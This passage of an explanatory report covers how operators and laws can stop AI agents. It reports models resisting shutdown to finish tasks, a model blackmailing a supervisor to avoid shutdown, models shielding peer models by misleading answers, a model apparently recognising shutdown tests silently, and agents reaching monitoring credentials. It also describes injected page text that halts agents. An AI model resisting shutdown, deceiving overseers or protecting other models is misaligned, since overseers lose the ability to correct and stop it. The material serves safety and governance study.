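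This protection can fail when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still take over, but he is now afraid to brake, even on a snowy road where he needs to slow down. Bob's car learned this from the interruptions of Adam's car, without ever being interrupted itself. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not have prevented this.

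Whether the problem arises depends on what the agents can observe. An agent that sees what all the others do can tell when a reward changed because another agent acted differently. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents are safe if their learning rule ignores interruptions and they keep trying every action often enough.

Agents that see only their own actions are not safe under the same conditions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. Agent B prefers 1 and chooses 0 only 10% of the time, to explore, so agent A earns a point 10% of the time when it chooses 0. If an operator interrupts B half the time and forces it to choose 1, A's success rate with 0 drops to 5%. A can't see why, so it learns that 0 is worse than it really is.

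The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether an operator interrupted any agent, and to have them all discard the interrupted steps. A's success rate in the remaining steps is 10% again. This works only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turned out. If an operator marked a step as interrupted whenever it ended in a crash, the agents would discard every crash and learn that crashes never happen.

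The repair also discards more experience as the population grows, because it keeps only the steps in which no agent was interrupted. If operators interrupt each agent independently in 1% of steps, two agents can keep 98% of their experience, a hundred can keep 37%, and a thousand can keep only about one step in 23,000. A large population would have to discard only the steps in which an interruption could have affected a given agent, which requires knowing which agents influence each other.

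These proofs concern simple algorithms that store a value for each action in a table, and language models don't learn that way. A similar problem could still arise when a developer trains a model on long agent runs. If an interrupted run counts as a failure, behaviour that avoids interruptions earns a higher score. Leaving interrupted runs out of training would remove that incentive. But if operators mostly interrupt agents that misbehave, leaving those runs out would also remove the penalty for misbehaving. The developer would then need to penalise misbehaviour separately.

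### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested how models react to being shut down in the middle of a task. According to Thorstad, they asked 13 models to solve maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

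The models had received a task and no instruction about shutdown, so this may seem unsurprising. The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 needed much stronger wording:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 88–95% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
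| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. A model can't both finish the problems and accept a shutdown, and it may not be clear which instruction matters more. They gave three models a stronger instruction, which also explained that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero even when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them, when a drive for self-preservation would be most expected to show.

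BlueDot, which runs AI safety training programmes, published a small replication of Palisade's shutdown test on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs when given Palisade's instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger test. It resisted in none of 100 runs when given DeepMind's clearer wording.

These later trials support the explanation that the models were trying to finish the task, at least in this setting. That is reassuring about their motives, but an operator has to deal with the resistance whatever its cause. Real instructions are often unclear, and few people who assign a task think to add that a stop takes priority over it. By the rule used earlier for rare failures, zero cases of resistance in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean up to about 300 of 10,000 agents keep going after a stop.

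Operators should word the shutdown instruction clearly, since this takes almost no effort, but where they put it can also matter. BlueDot notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An operator usually controls the system prompt, while users write the messages. In a hierarchy of agents, the orchestrator writes the tasks for its sub-agents and may leave the instruction out. The harness could add it to every task automatically.

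Thorstad gives further reasons not to treat these tests as evidence that AI systems will be hard to shut down. The models weren't doing anything harmful, the researchers used only one kind of task, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other 12 models could even be evidence against widespread resistance. But he is mainly arguing against the claim that people couldn't stop an AI system from causing an existential catastrophe. A company that moves customer records has reason to worry about much smaller failures, because if 2% of its 121 agents ignore a stop, two or three will keep deleting records.

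An agent can also pressure the person who orders the stop. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This was one contrived scenario, and clearer instructions might have changed the result. A simple precaution is to let any of several people order a stop, so that pressuring one of them doesn't prevent it.

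### Models that protect other models

In a population, one agent may have to shut down another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by researchers at two University of California campuses, tests how models behave in this situation. The researchers gave models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. They told the models only about their past interactions with that model and did not ask them to protect it.

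All eight models in one study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes tried to protect another model from being shut down. Their methods ranged from giving misleading answers to interfering with the shutdown. They protected even models that had been uncooperative with them, but protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

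The 99% is the highest rate, not a typical one, and the scenarios were fictional. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario from an earlier version of the study, in which an invented company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. A model may treat such a scenario as a story and act as a character in it would.

The explanation for the maths results fits less well here, because protecting the other model wasn't part of the assigned task. But a model might still reason that the company would regret losing a useful system. Researchers could test this by replacing the other model with an ordinary database that had been equally useful. If models resisted deleting the database just as often, their resistance would reflect caution about deletion rather than a tendency to protect other models. It would also help to tell the models that the shutdown has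 priority over everything else, since that instruction nearly eliminated resistance in the maths tests.

Until these questions are answered, operators have good reason not to make a stop depend on agents. If operators halt every agent directly from a register, they don't have to rely on an orchestrator that might protect its sub-agents. A monitor that runs on a language model could also mislead operators about an agent at risk of shutdown. To test for this, operators can plant cases in which an inaccurate report would save another agent, and check whether the monitor still reports accurately.

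### Text that halts someone else's agent

A website owner can't end the process running a stranger's agent or cancel the agent's access to a model. But the agent reads the site's pages, so the owner could use prompt injection as a defence, by placing text there that leads the agent to stop.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure how well this works. The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal details or looking for weaknesses in a website. The agents ran on four mainstream models and one "uncensored" model with its safety training removed. The researchers always placed the text on the second page an agent visited and made sure the agent read it. The results therefore measure only obedience, and are an upper limit on how well the method would work on a real site, where an agent might never load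 the page.

The study compared four kinds of text: a direct command to stop, a legal warning that cited real computer-crime laws, a string of characters that a program had optimised to make a model refuse, and AutoGuard, which came from an automated search for text that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

On average across 13 combinations of model and set-up, AutoGuard halted 47% of the agents that hadn't already refused. The direct command halted 46%, the legal warning 23% and the optimised string 4%. The rates varied widely. AutoGuard reached 98% with one version of Grok 4.3, while Google's Gemma 4 halted only 9% of the time on average across the four texts.

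An attacker can also use a system prompt to tell an agent to ignore such text. In tests with such a prompt, AutoGuard's average fell to 16% and the direct command's to 8%. The uncensored model still halted in 39% of runs with AutoGuard, but almost never with the legal warning.

The text also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. The researchers ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2, which completed 79% of them without any text in its path:

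| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 53% | 1% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal warning | 32% | 2% |
| Optimised string | 6% | 48% |

If 1,000 agents visited a site and 10 were harmful, AutoGuard would, at these rates, halt five of the harmful ones and cause about 560 of the other 990 to fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk download pages. That would reduce these failures, but agents with a legitimate reason to make a payment would still encounter the text.

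More fundamentally, using web page text to stop agents conflicts with security. An agent that obeys such text is also open to instructions from attackers, who could use the same method to halt a competitor's agents. Developers are trying to make their models ignore instructions in web pages, and if they succeed, this kind of stop will work less often. Lee and colleagues see the text as a stopgap until websites can give agents binding limits through an authenticated channel. A well-run agent could then check who had sent a stop, though a malicious one could still ignore it.

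The results are also limited because the researchers ran each combination only once, tested harmless tasks on a single model, and measured whether agents halted, not whether they had done harm. At present, text on a page might slow an attack by a group of agents but can't be relied on to end one. Even at the best rate of 98%, 13 of 700 agents would continue.

### Stand-down drills

An operator can measure obedience in its own agents with the stand-down drill described earlier. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey a stop, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. The drill's two checks, on activity and on access, can fail separately:

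| | Agents stop acting | Agents keep trying |
|---|---|---|
| **Access is gone** | Both parts of the stop worked | The agents disobeyed, but can do little |
| **Access remains** | The agents obeyed, but could resume | Both parts of the stop failed |

A drill that cuts agents' access and orders them to stop at the same time may not reveal disobedience, because an agent that would have disobeyed may have no way to continue. It is better to run the drill twice on test data. In one run, the operator orders the agents to stop but leaves their access in place, then counts how many act again. In the other, the operator cuts their access without telling them, then tries every credential they held to see whether any still works.

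A shutdown drill should take place while the agents are in the middle of shared work, with unfinished tasks and messages from other agents urging them to continue. The experiments on unclear instructions and on protecting other models both suggest that an agent tested alone, with nothing left to do, would obey more readily. The drill should also look like ordinary work. Lee and colleagues cite audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without writing this down. An agent that recognises a drill may behave better than it would in a real emergency, and its chain of thought may not show that it recognised the drill.

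A large team will often fail to stop completely even if each agent almost always obeys. If each of the 121 record-moving agents has a 1% chance of ignoring the order, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99^121, or about 30%. To raise that chance to 95%, each agent could ignore no more than about one order in 2,400. To demonstrate a rate that low, the operator would need around 7,000 trials without a failure, or 58 drills with the whole team. Because instances of one model tend to fail together, the operator would actually need more drills than that. The operator would also have to repeat the drills after changing the model or system prompt.

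No practical number of drills can therefore make an operator sure that every agent will obey. Checking that a cancelled credential no longer works is much easier, because the result doesn't depend on how a model interprets an order. An operator can use the credential check to decide whether the agents are safe to deploy, and the drills to decide how long to wait after a soft stop before cutting off their access.

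## Balancing autonomy against monitoring and the power to stop

Companies use agents to save people's attention, but checking the agents' decisions uses some of it up. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to check one decision and can do this for 100 hours a month. Checking all of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August 2026 would take about 83,000 people, while checking one in a thousand would take about 83. Logs need less attention, but they cost money and can expose private information, and needless stops waste good work. So an operator has to choose which actions to check beforehand and how strong the evidence must be before halting anything.

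### Which actions a fast stop can cover

If an agent edits a file in a system that keeps old versions, someone can undo a bad edit in a minute. The operator can let the agent make such edits without approval, record them, and rely on a fast stop to keep one bad edit from becoming thousands. But stopping an agent after it has published patients' medical records can't undo the disclosure, so the check has to come before publication.

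A check is worth making if it costs less than p × d × L, where p is the chance that the action is bad, d is the share of bad actions the check catches, and L is the loss from a bad action that goes through. Suppose a check costs $1 of someone's time and catches 90% of bad actions. If a bad edit costs $10 to repair, checking is worthwhile only if more than one edit in nine is bad. If publishing the wrong file costs $100,000, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one file in 90,000 is bad.

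Many actions fall between these two. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that may still be pending when the agent stops. If the company holds every payment for an hour, stopping the agent within that hour prevents the loss, so the company can let agents make more payments without approval.

The speed of the stop also determines how loose the limits can be. Suppose a group of agents can do $500 of repairable damage a minute, and the operator can tolerate $5,000 in total. A stop that takes ten minutes is fast enough. If it takes an hour, the operator needs limits that keep the damage to about $83 a minute.

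Large numbers of agents can make reversible actions irreversible in practice. If undoing one action takes a minute, undoing the 126,000 actions in the earlier example would take 2,100 hours.

People who approve an agent's actions often can't tell which ones they could undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

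Experienced users already seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on stopping agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted agents more often. These measurements don't show that their agents did less harm.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

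Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and nobody knows yet whether it is real. Let q be the chance that it is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and H the harm that a stop would avert if the alarm is real. Carrying on loses qH on average. Stopping loses (1 − q)C on average, because the stop is needless only if the alarm is false. The operator should stop when qH is larger than (1 − q)C, which rearranges to:

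q > C/(C + H)

If a needless stop costs $20,000 and a real incident would do $1 million of harm, the threshold is 2%, so the operator should stop even if 19 out of 20 alarms are false. If the incident would do only $50,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 29%. In the earlier example, about 8% of alarms were real, so the operator should stop in the first case and carry on in the second.

The second answer changes if only the suspect agent is halted. If that costs $2,000, the threshold falls to 4%, and an alarm with an 8% chance of being real is enough to justify the stop. JetStream Security sells a switch for this purpose. In Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), the company's chief executive claims that customers can stop one system while "everything else keeps running", though the article gives no test results.

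A narrow stop also has to hit the right agent. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. If the operator picks the right agent only half the time, the $2,000 stop averts $25,000 on average instead of $50,000, and the threshold rises to 7%.

### Slowing, restricting, quarantining and halting

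Operators usually have more choices than stopping or carrying on. They can slow the agents down, restrict them to reading, quarantine them from other agents and the network, or halt them. Suppose an incident would do $100,000 of harm, and the four responses have these invented costs and effects:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm averted if it is real | Best choice once q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
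| Slow down | $500 | $30,000 | 2% |
| Restrict to reading | $2,000 | $60,000 | 5% |
| Quarantine | $6,000 | $85,000 | 14% |
| Halt | $20,000 | $100,000 | 48% |

The last column applies the stopping rule to each step up. Moving from read-only access to quarantine costs another $4,000 if the alarm is false and averts another $25,000 if it is real, so the step is worthwhile when q is above 4,000/(4,000 + 25,000), or 14%.

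If the operator could only halt the agents, the threshold for acting would be 17%, so an alarm with an 8% chance of being real would lead to no action. With all four responses available, the operator would restrict the agents to reading. The operator can also change the response as evidence comes in, moving to quarantine if someone finds a suspicious message and q rises to 20%, or returning the agents to work if that message turns out to be part of the job and q falls to 1%.

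The right order of steps depends on the danger. Read-only agents can still leak data, so an operator worried about leaks should go straight to quarantine. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, also provides for graduated responses and would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

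### What the rule leaves out

H is the hardest number to estimate. An operator may know what incidents usually cost but have little idea of the worst case, which can matter more. Suppose a real alarm has a 99% chance of meaning $10,000 of harm and a 1% chance of meaning $10 million. The average harm is about $110,000. If stopping costs $20,000, the usual harm justifies a stop only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 67%, but the average harm justifies one above 15%. An operator who considers only the usual case will therefore let the agents keep running far too often.

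Operators may also leave harm to others out of H, which makes H too low and leads them to stop their agents too late. In July, for example, the breach was at Hugging Face, although OpenAI ran the agents.

The rule also applies to one alarm at a time. Ten alarms from the same faulty detector should hardly change q, while alarms from three detectors that use different evidence should raise it a lot. The effects of separate pauses can also interact. A job that needs four uninterrupted hours will never finish if the operator pauses it every three, even though each pause seems to do little harm. Each alarm also leaves less attention for the next one.

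### When reviewers have too much to check

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens when a rule like this sends its alarms to a tired person. It assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 50 to letting through an action that should be blocked, so the threshold is about 2%. On a test set of 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, sending nearly everything to a reviewer gave the lowest loss, provided the reviewer never made a mistake.

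Turan then simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending this reviewer more actions made the system less safe. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received 64% of all actions.

An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. If 50 harmless actions come first and the guard sends 88% of them for review, the reviewer sees 44 before the malicious one. That is 19 over capacity, and the reviewer then has roughly a 40% chance of approving the malicious action. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer sees 13 and is still fresh when the malicious action arrives.

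Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the fatigue he assumed. Limited evidence from real people points the same way. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

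Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

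*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes poor review partly to complacency about automation and to the shortcuts people take when they are overloaded. One possible remedy is to have agents ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading the plans more carefully, although people also reject plans simply because they prefer another approach.

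Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. They also suggest planting known errors among the approvals to measure how many the reviewers catch, and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills they need. With this limit on load, adding agents doesn't produce more finished work unless the company also adds reviewers or reduces how much needs review.

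### Human or automatic stopping

A person reviewing an alarm can use context that the monitor lacks, but the agents may keep running during the review. Suppose 8% of alarms are real, and a person takes 18 minutes to decide and is always correct. If a real incident does h dollars of harm a minute, waiting for the person costs an average of 0.08 × 18 × h = 1.44h dollars per alarm. If each needless automatic stop costs $2,000, stopping automatically costs an average of 0.92 × $2,000 = $1,840 per alarm. Automatic stopping is therefore better if a real incident does more than about $1,300 of harm a minute.

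The operator can also pause the agents automatically and let the person decide whether to resume. If an 18-minute pause costs $100, pausing is better than letting the agents run when a real incident would do more than about $64 of harm a minute. That threshold no longer applies if the pause is dangerous, as it would be for agents that control the cooling of a vaccine store.

Check Point generally prefers steering agents to stopping them, but makes an exception for agents under an attacker's control. ETN reports that these need an immediate automatic stop because people can't react fast enough, while overeager agents can be steered. The distinction is useful if a monitor can make it quickly. But the agents in the July incident were overeager rather than hijacked, and they did enough harm to justify a stop.

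Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff paged about a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false. Nobody has to prove that the agents are dangerous. If the responders had followed such a rule on 27 June, they would have paused the run.

The rule lets the agents keep running during those 30 minutes, which makes sense when an alert is probably false and a pause would be disruptive. Pausing a research evaluation would probably disrupt little because no customers are waiting for it, so OpenAI could reasonably pause first for its most severe alerts. A company whose agents answer customers' calls has more reason to wait before pausing them.

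A person also has to respond to the alert. OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends evaluations if nobody responds within "a short period of time", which it does not define. It also plans tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of task, so that a mistaken automatic stop would interrupt less work.

### Lessons from financial markets

Stock markets have used automatic stops for decades. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. A 7% fall triggered the pause on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

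Even a short pause may help. During the flash crash of 2010, an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits tripped on the first day of trading and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the system. A common explanation is that the two limits were too close together, so investors rushed to sell before the second one shut them out.

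Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows how expensive it can be to have no automatic stop. Before trading began on 1 August 2012, a technician had copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. Old code on the eighth began to send unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

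An internal system sent the firm's staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. One attempt made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight built up positions of more than $6 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that point might have prevented nearly all the loss. A ten-minute delay in a real incident cost about $100 million. Even if a needless halt had cost $1 million, a 1% chance of a serious fault would have justified halting under the stopping rule.

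Market circuit breakers, which Reid and colleagues describe as the standard model for halting failures that spread between organisations, rely on a price that everyone can see and an exchange that handles every trade. Agents have no equivalent measure of harm, and they can act through many services that no single switch controls. A pause also gives traders time to reconsider, while paused agents resume with the same instructions and faults unless someone changes them. Knight's case is a closer match because one firm controlled all the software, but even there the harm showed up in a single account that a simple limit could have covered.

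### Do frequent stops lead people to bypass controls?

There is good evidence that frequent permission prompts lead some users to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports it examined. Some of those users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in each session. Check Point warns that users will also turn off security tools that interrupt work too readily. This seems likely, although the figures cover only prompts, and stops are rarer.

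A strict control can protect less than a milder one if more users turn it off. If the strict control catches 90% of bad actions but half of users turn it off, it catches 45% overall. A milder control that catches 80% and that only 5% of users turn off catches 76% overall.

Employers can prevent staff from changing the setting, but staff may then run agents on their own laptops, where the company has no kill switch. Making false alarms less disruptive avoids this problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

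The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. If these errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one. A control that ended the session at the first false alarm would cut short more than half of such sessions, and users would soon turn it off. In auto mode, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

The disadvantage is that an agent doing something dangerous also gets to try again. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If each attempt had a 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would succeed at least once about 43% of the time. For actions that could do severe and permanent harm, a single block should therefore pause the agent.

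### The switch as a target and a point of failure

An attacker, or an employee who makes a mistake, could do a lot of damage with a switch that can halt 30,000 agents. The switch could also be broken when someone needs it. IT Brew asks whether agents that can escape their limits could also turn off a kill switch. This concern is realistic because OpenAI's agents reached credentials for the monitoring system's sensors during the July incident.

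A legitimate order can also stop far more than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

A kill switch may affect many companies that have no control over it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work overnight. A-Team Insight notes that shutting down a data centre could affect unrelated customers and create new risks in capital markets. The C in the stopping rule should therefore include the losses of these companies and customers, just as H should include harm to outsiders.

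Barlet advises companies to avoid depending on one provider and to look for alternative models. This keeps the business running, but agents that switch providers automatically would also keep running after an operator cut them off from the first model. A person should have to approve the change of provider.

Operators can make the broadest stop harder to misuse by requiring two people to order it. Suppose five people hold keys, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If any one key can halt everything, the attacker has about a 5% chance of being able to do so. Requiring two keys reduces that chance to about 0.1%. The rule adds little risk of delay. If each person has an 80% chance of responding within five minutes, at least two of the five will do so 99.3% of the time. A single person should still be able to order narrower stops, since a mistaken one does much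 less harm.

The switch should also have no power except to stop agents. Someone who stole its credentials could then cause an outage but couldn't give the agents new instructions. The credentials should be kept on a system that no agent can reach. A second switch at another layer guards against the first one failing. If each fails one time in 20, and they fail independently, both will fail only one time in 400. But their failures won't be independent if they share a login system or a network, and each extra switch gives an attacker another way to cause an outage.

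A working switch would still be an improvement for many companies, despite these risks. According to ITPro, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

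## Who may stop agents, and under what law

A company with a working kill switch can use it only on agents it has the right and the means to halt. When agents from several organisations work together, there may be no one who has both for all of them. A law can authorise officials to order a stop, but they still need to send the order to someone who can carry it out.

### Agents under one operator, or several

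An operator that governs all its agents needs to decide which employees may order a stop. If another company supplies the model, the contract should specify when that company may cut the agents off.

Suppose instead that 40 retailers each bring 50 agents to an online wholesale market. Each retailer can halt only its own 50. The market's operator can close the market or exclude an agent, which ends the trading there, but the agents keep running and may place the same orders elsewhere. Halting all 2,000 requires a rule that every retailer stops its agents when told to. Even if each retailer independently has a 95% chance of complying within five minutes, the chance that all 40 do so is only about 13%. The operator therefore also needs a way to cancel every agent's access without waiting for the retailers.

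The members should agree beforehand who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who pays for a false alarm. Otherwise, a retailer that loses a day's sales because of a rival's faulty agent has good reason to resist the next order to stop.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents that launched in January 2026, is an example of the open setting. People connect their own agents to the site, where the agents post and comment. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, which found that anyone could access the site's database, reported that only about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. A simple script could register agents in bulk, so the registration count doesn't show how many agents were running.

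The site's owner could delete posts, cancel accounts or take the whole site offline. Any of these would end the agents' contact through Moltbook but would not stop the agents, which ran on machines their owners controlled. About 17,000 people would have had to act to stop them all. The companies that supplied the models could have cut off many agents at once, but they would first have had to identify which requests came from agents on Moltbook.

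The open database also let outsiders take over agents' accounts. A platform that can't tell an agent's owner from an intruder can't reliably ask the owner to stop it. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, which gave it control of the site but no way to shut down agents that other people run.

### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model file, so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can later withdraw the file, but it can't disable existing copies, because they run without contacting the developer.

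Other companies can still act. Suppose 1,000 agents running on an openly released model attack a business, with 500 on machines rented from one cloud provider, 300 on machines from a second provider, and 200 on the attacker's own computers. Each cloud provider can shut down its machines once someone identifies them. An internet provider may be able to disconnect the remaining 200 agents, and the services those agents use can cancel their accounts.

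The target can also block the agents, as Hugging Face did on 13 July, but they can still attack someone else. Sites that distribute the model can remove it to prevent new downloads. But nobody coordinates all these companies, and the attacker can move agents from the first cloud provider to a third while slower companies are still deciding.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. These are the main terms of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu's office published:

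| Provision | Terms |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required capabilities | Stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
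| Who orders a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Maximum penalties | $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

A company has to meet all three conditions in the second row, and the revenue figure includes its affiliates. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

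The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

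Only the third requires harm. Read literally, the definition of loss of control covers the booking agent that followed planted instructions and sent a traveller's passport details to a stranger. A large company might see many such cases a month and would have to report each one within 15 days. An order must be proportionate, so the Secretary shouldn't shut down a model because of one booking agent, but the definition is little help in picking out real emergencies.

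The definition is narrow in that it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". If tests showed that a widely used model would sabotage its own shutdown, the Secretary would have to wait until it did so in ordinary use. The department would revise its definitions of covered systems and companies every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the department would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's instruction to update definitions doesn't mention incidents.

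A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and notify users where practicable. The department then checks compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

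The fixed penalties are a much smaller share of revenue for the largest companies. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose about 15 days' revenue for each day it defied an order, while one with $50 billion would lose about three and a half hours' worth. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, so a company couldn't necessarily keep its model running by paying the fine.

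### Coordinated agents under the bill

An order to one company would be enough to stop a group of agents if they all used its hosted model. The power to suspend a "use pattern" might also allow a narrower stop, such as cutting off every agent that writes to a particular message board, if the company can identify those agents from its records. But the bill doesn't require a register of agents, or any way to find the programs they have started.

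The Secretary would find it harder to act against a group of agents that uses several models. If 1,000 agents did $150 million of damage, and three companies' models were each responsible for a third of it, none of the models would reach the $100 million threshold, although the loss-of-control definition might still apply. The Secretary would also have to confirm that all three companies were covered, and order each of them to act.

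If one of the three hosts an openly released model, it can stop only its own copy. A developer that publishes the weights but doesn't host the model or earn much from it wouldn't be covered. The department has to consider how developers release their weights when it updates its definitions. It could extend the law to more developers, but those developers still couldn't control copies on other people's machines.

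It isn't clear that the bill would have applied to the July incident, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that it addresses the problems the incident caused. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that term might still exclude the agents from its scope.

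The coverage rules are a second obstacle. OpenAI didn't sell the research model that most of the agents used, so an order might have covered only the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The department would also have needed to know which company to send the order to, and Hugging Face didn't yet know that the agents were OpenAI's when it shut them out.

### Other bills and laws

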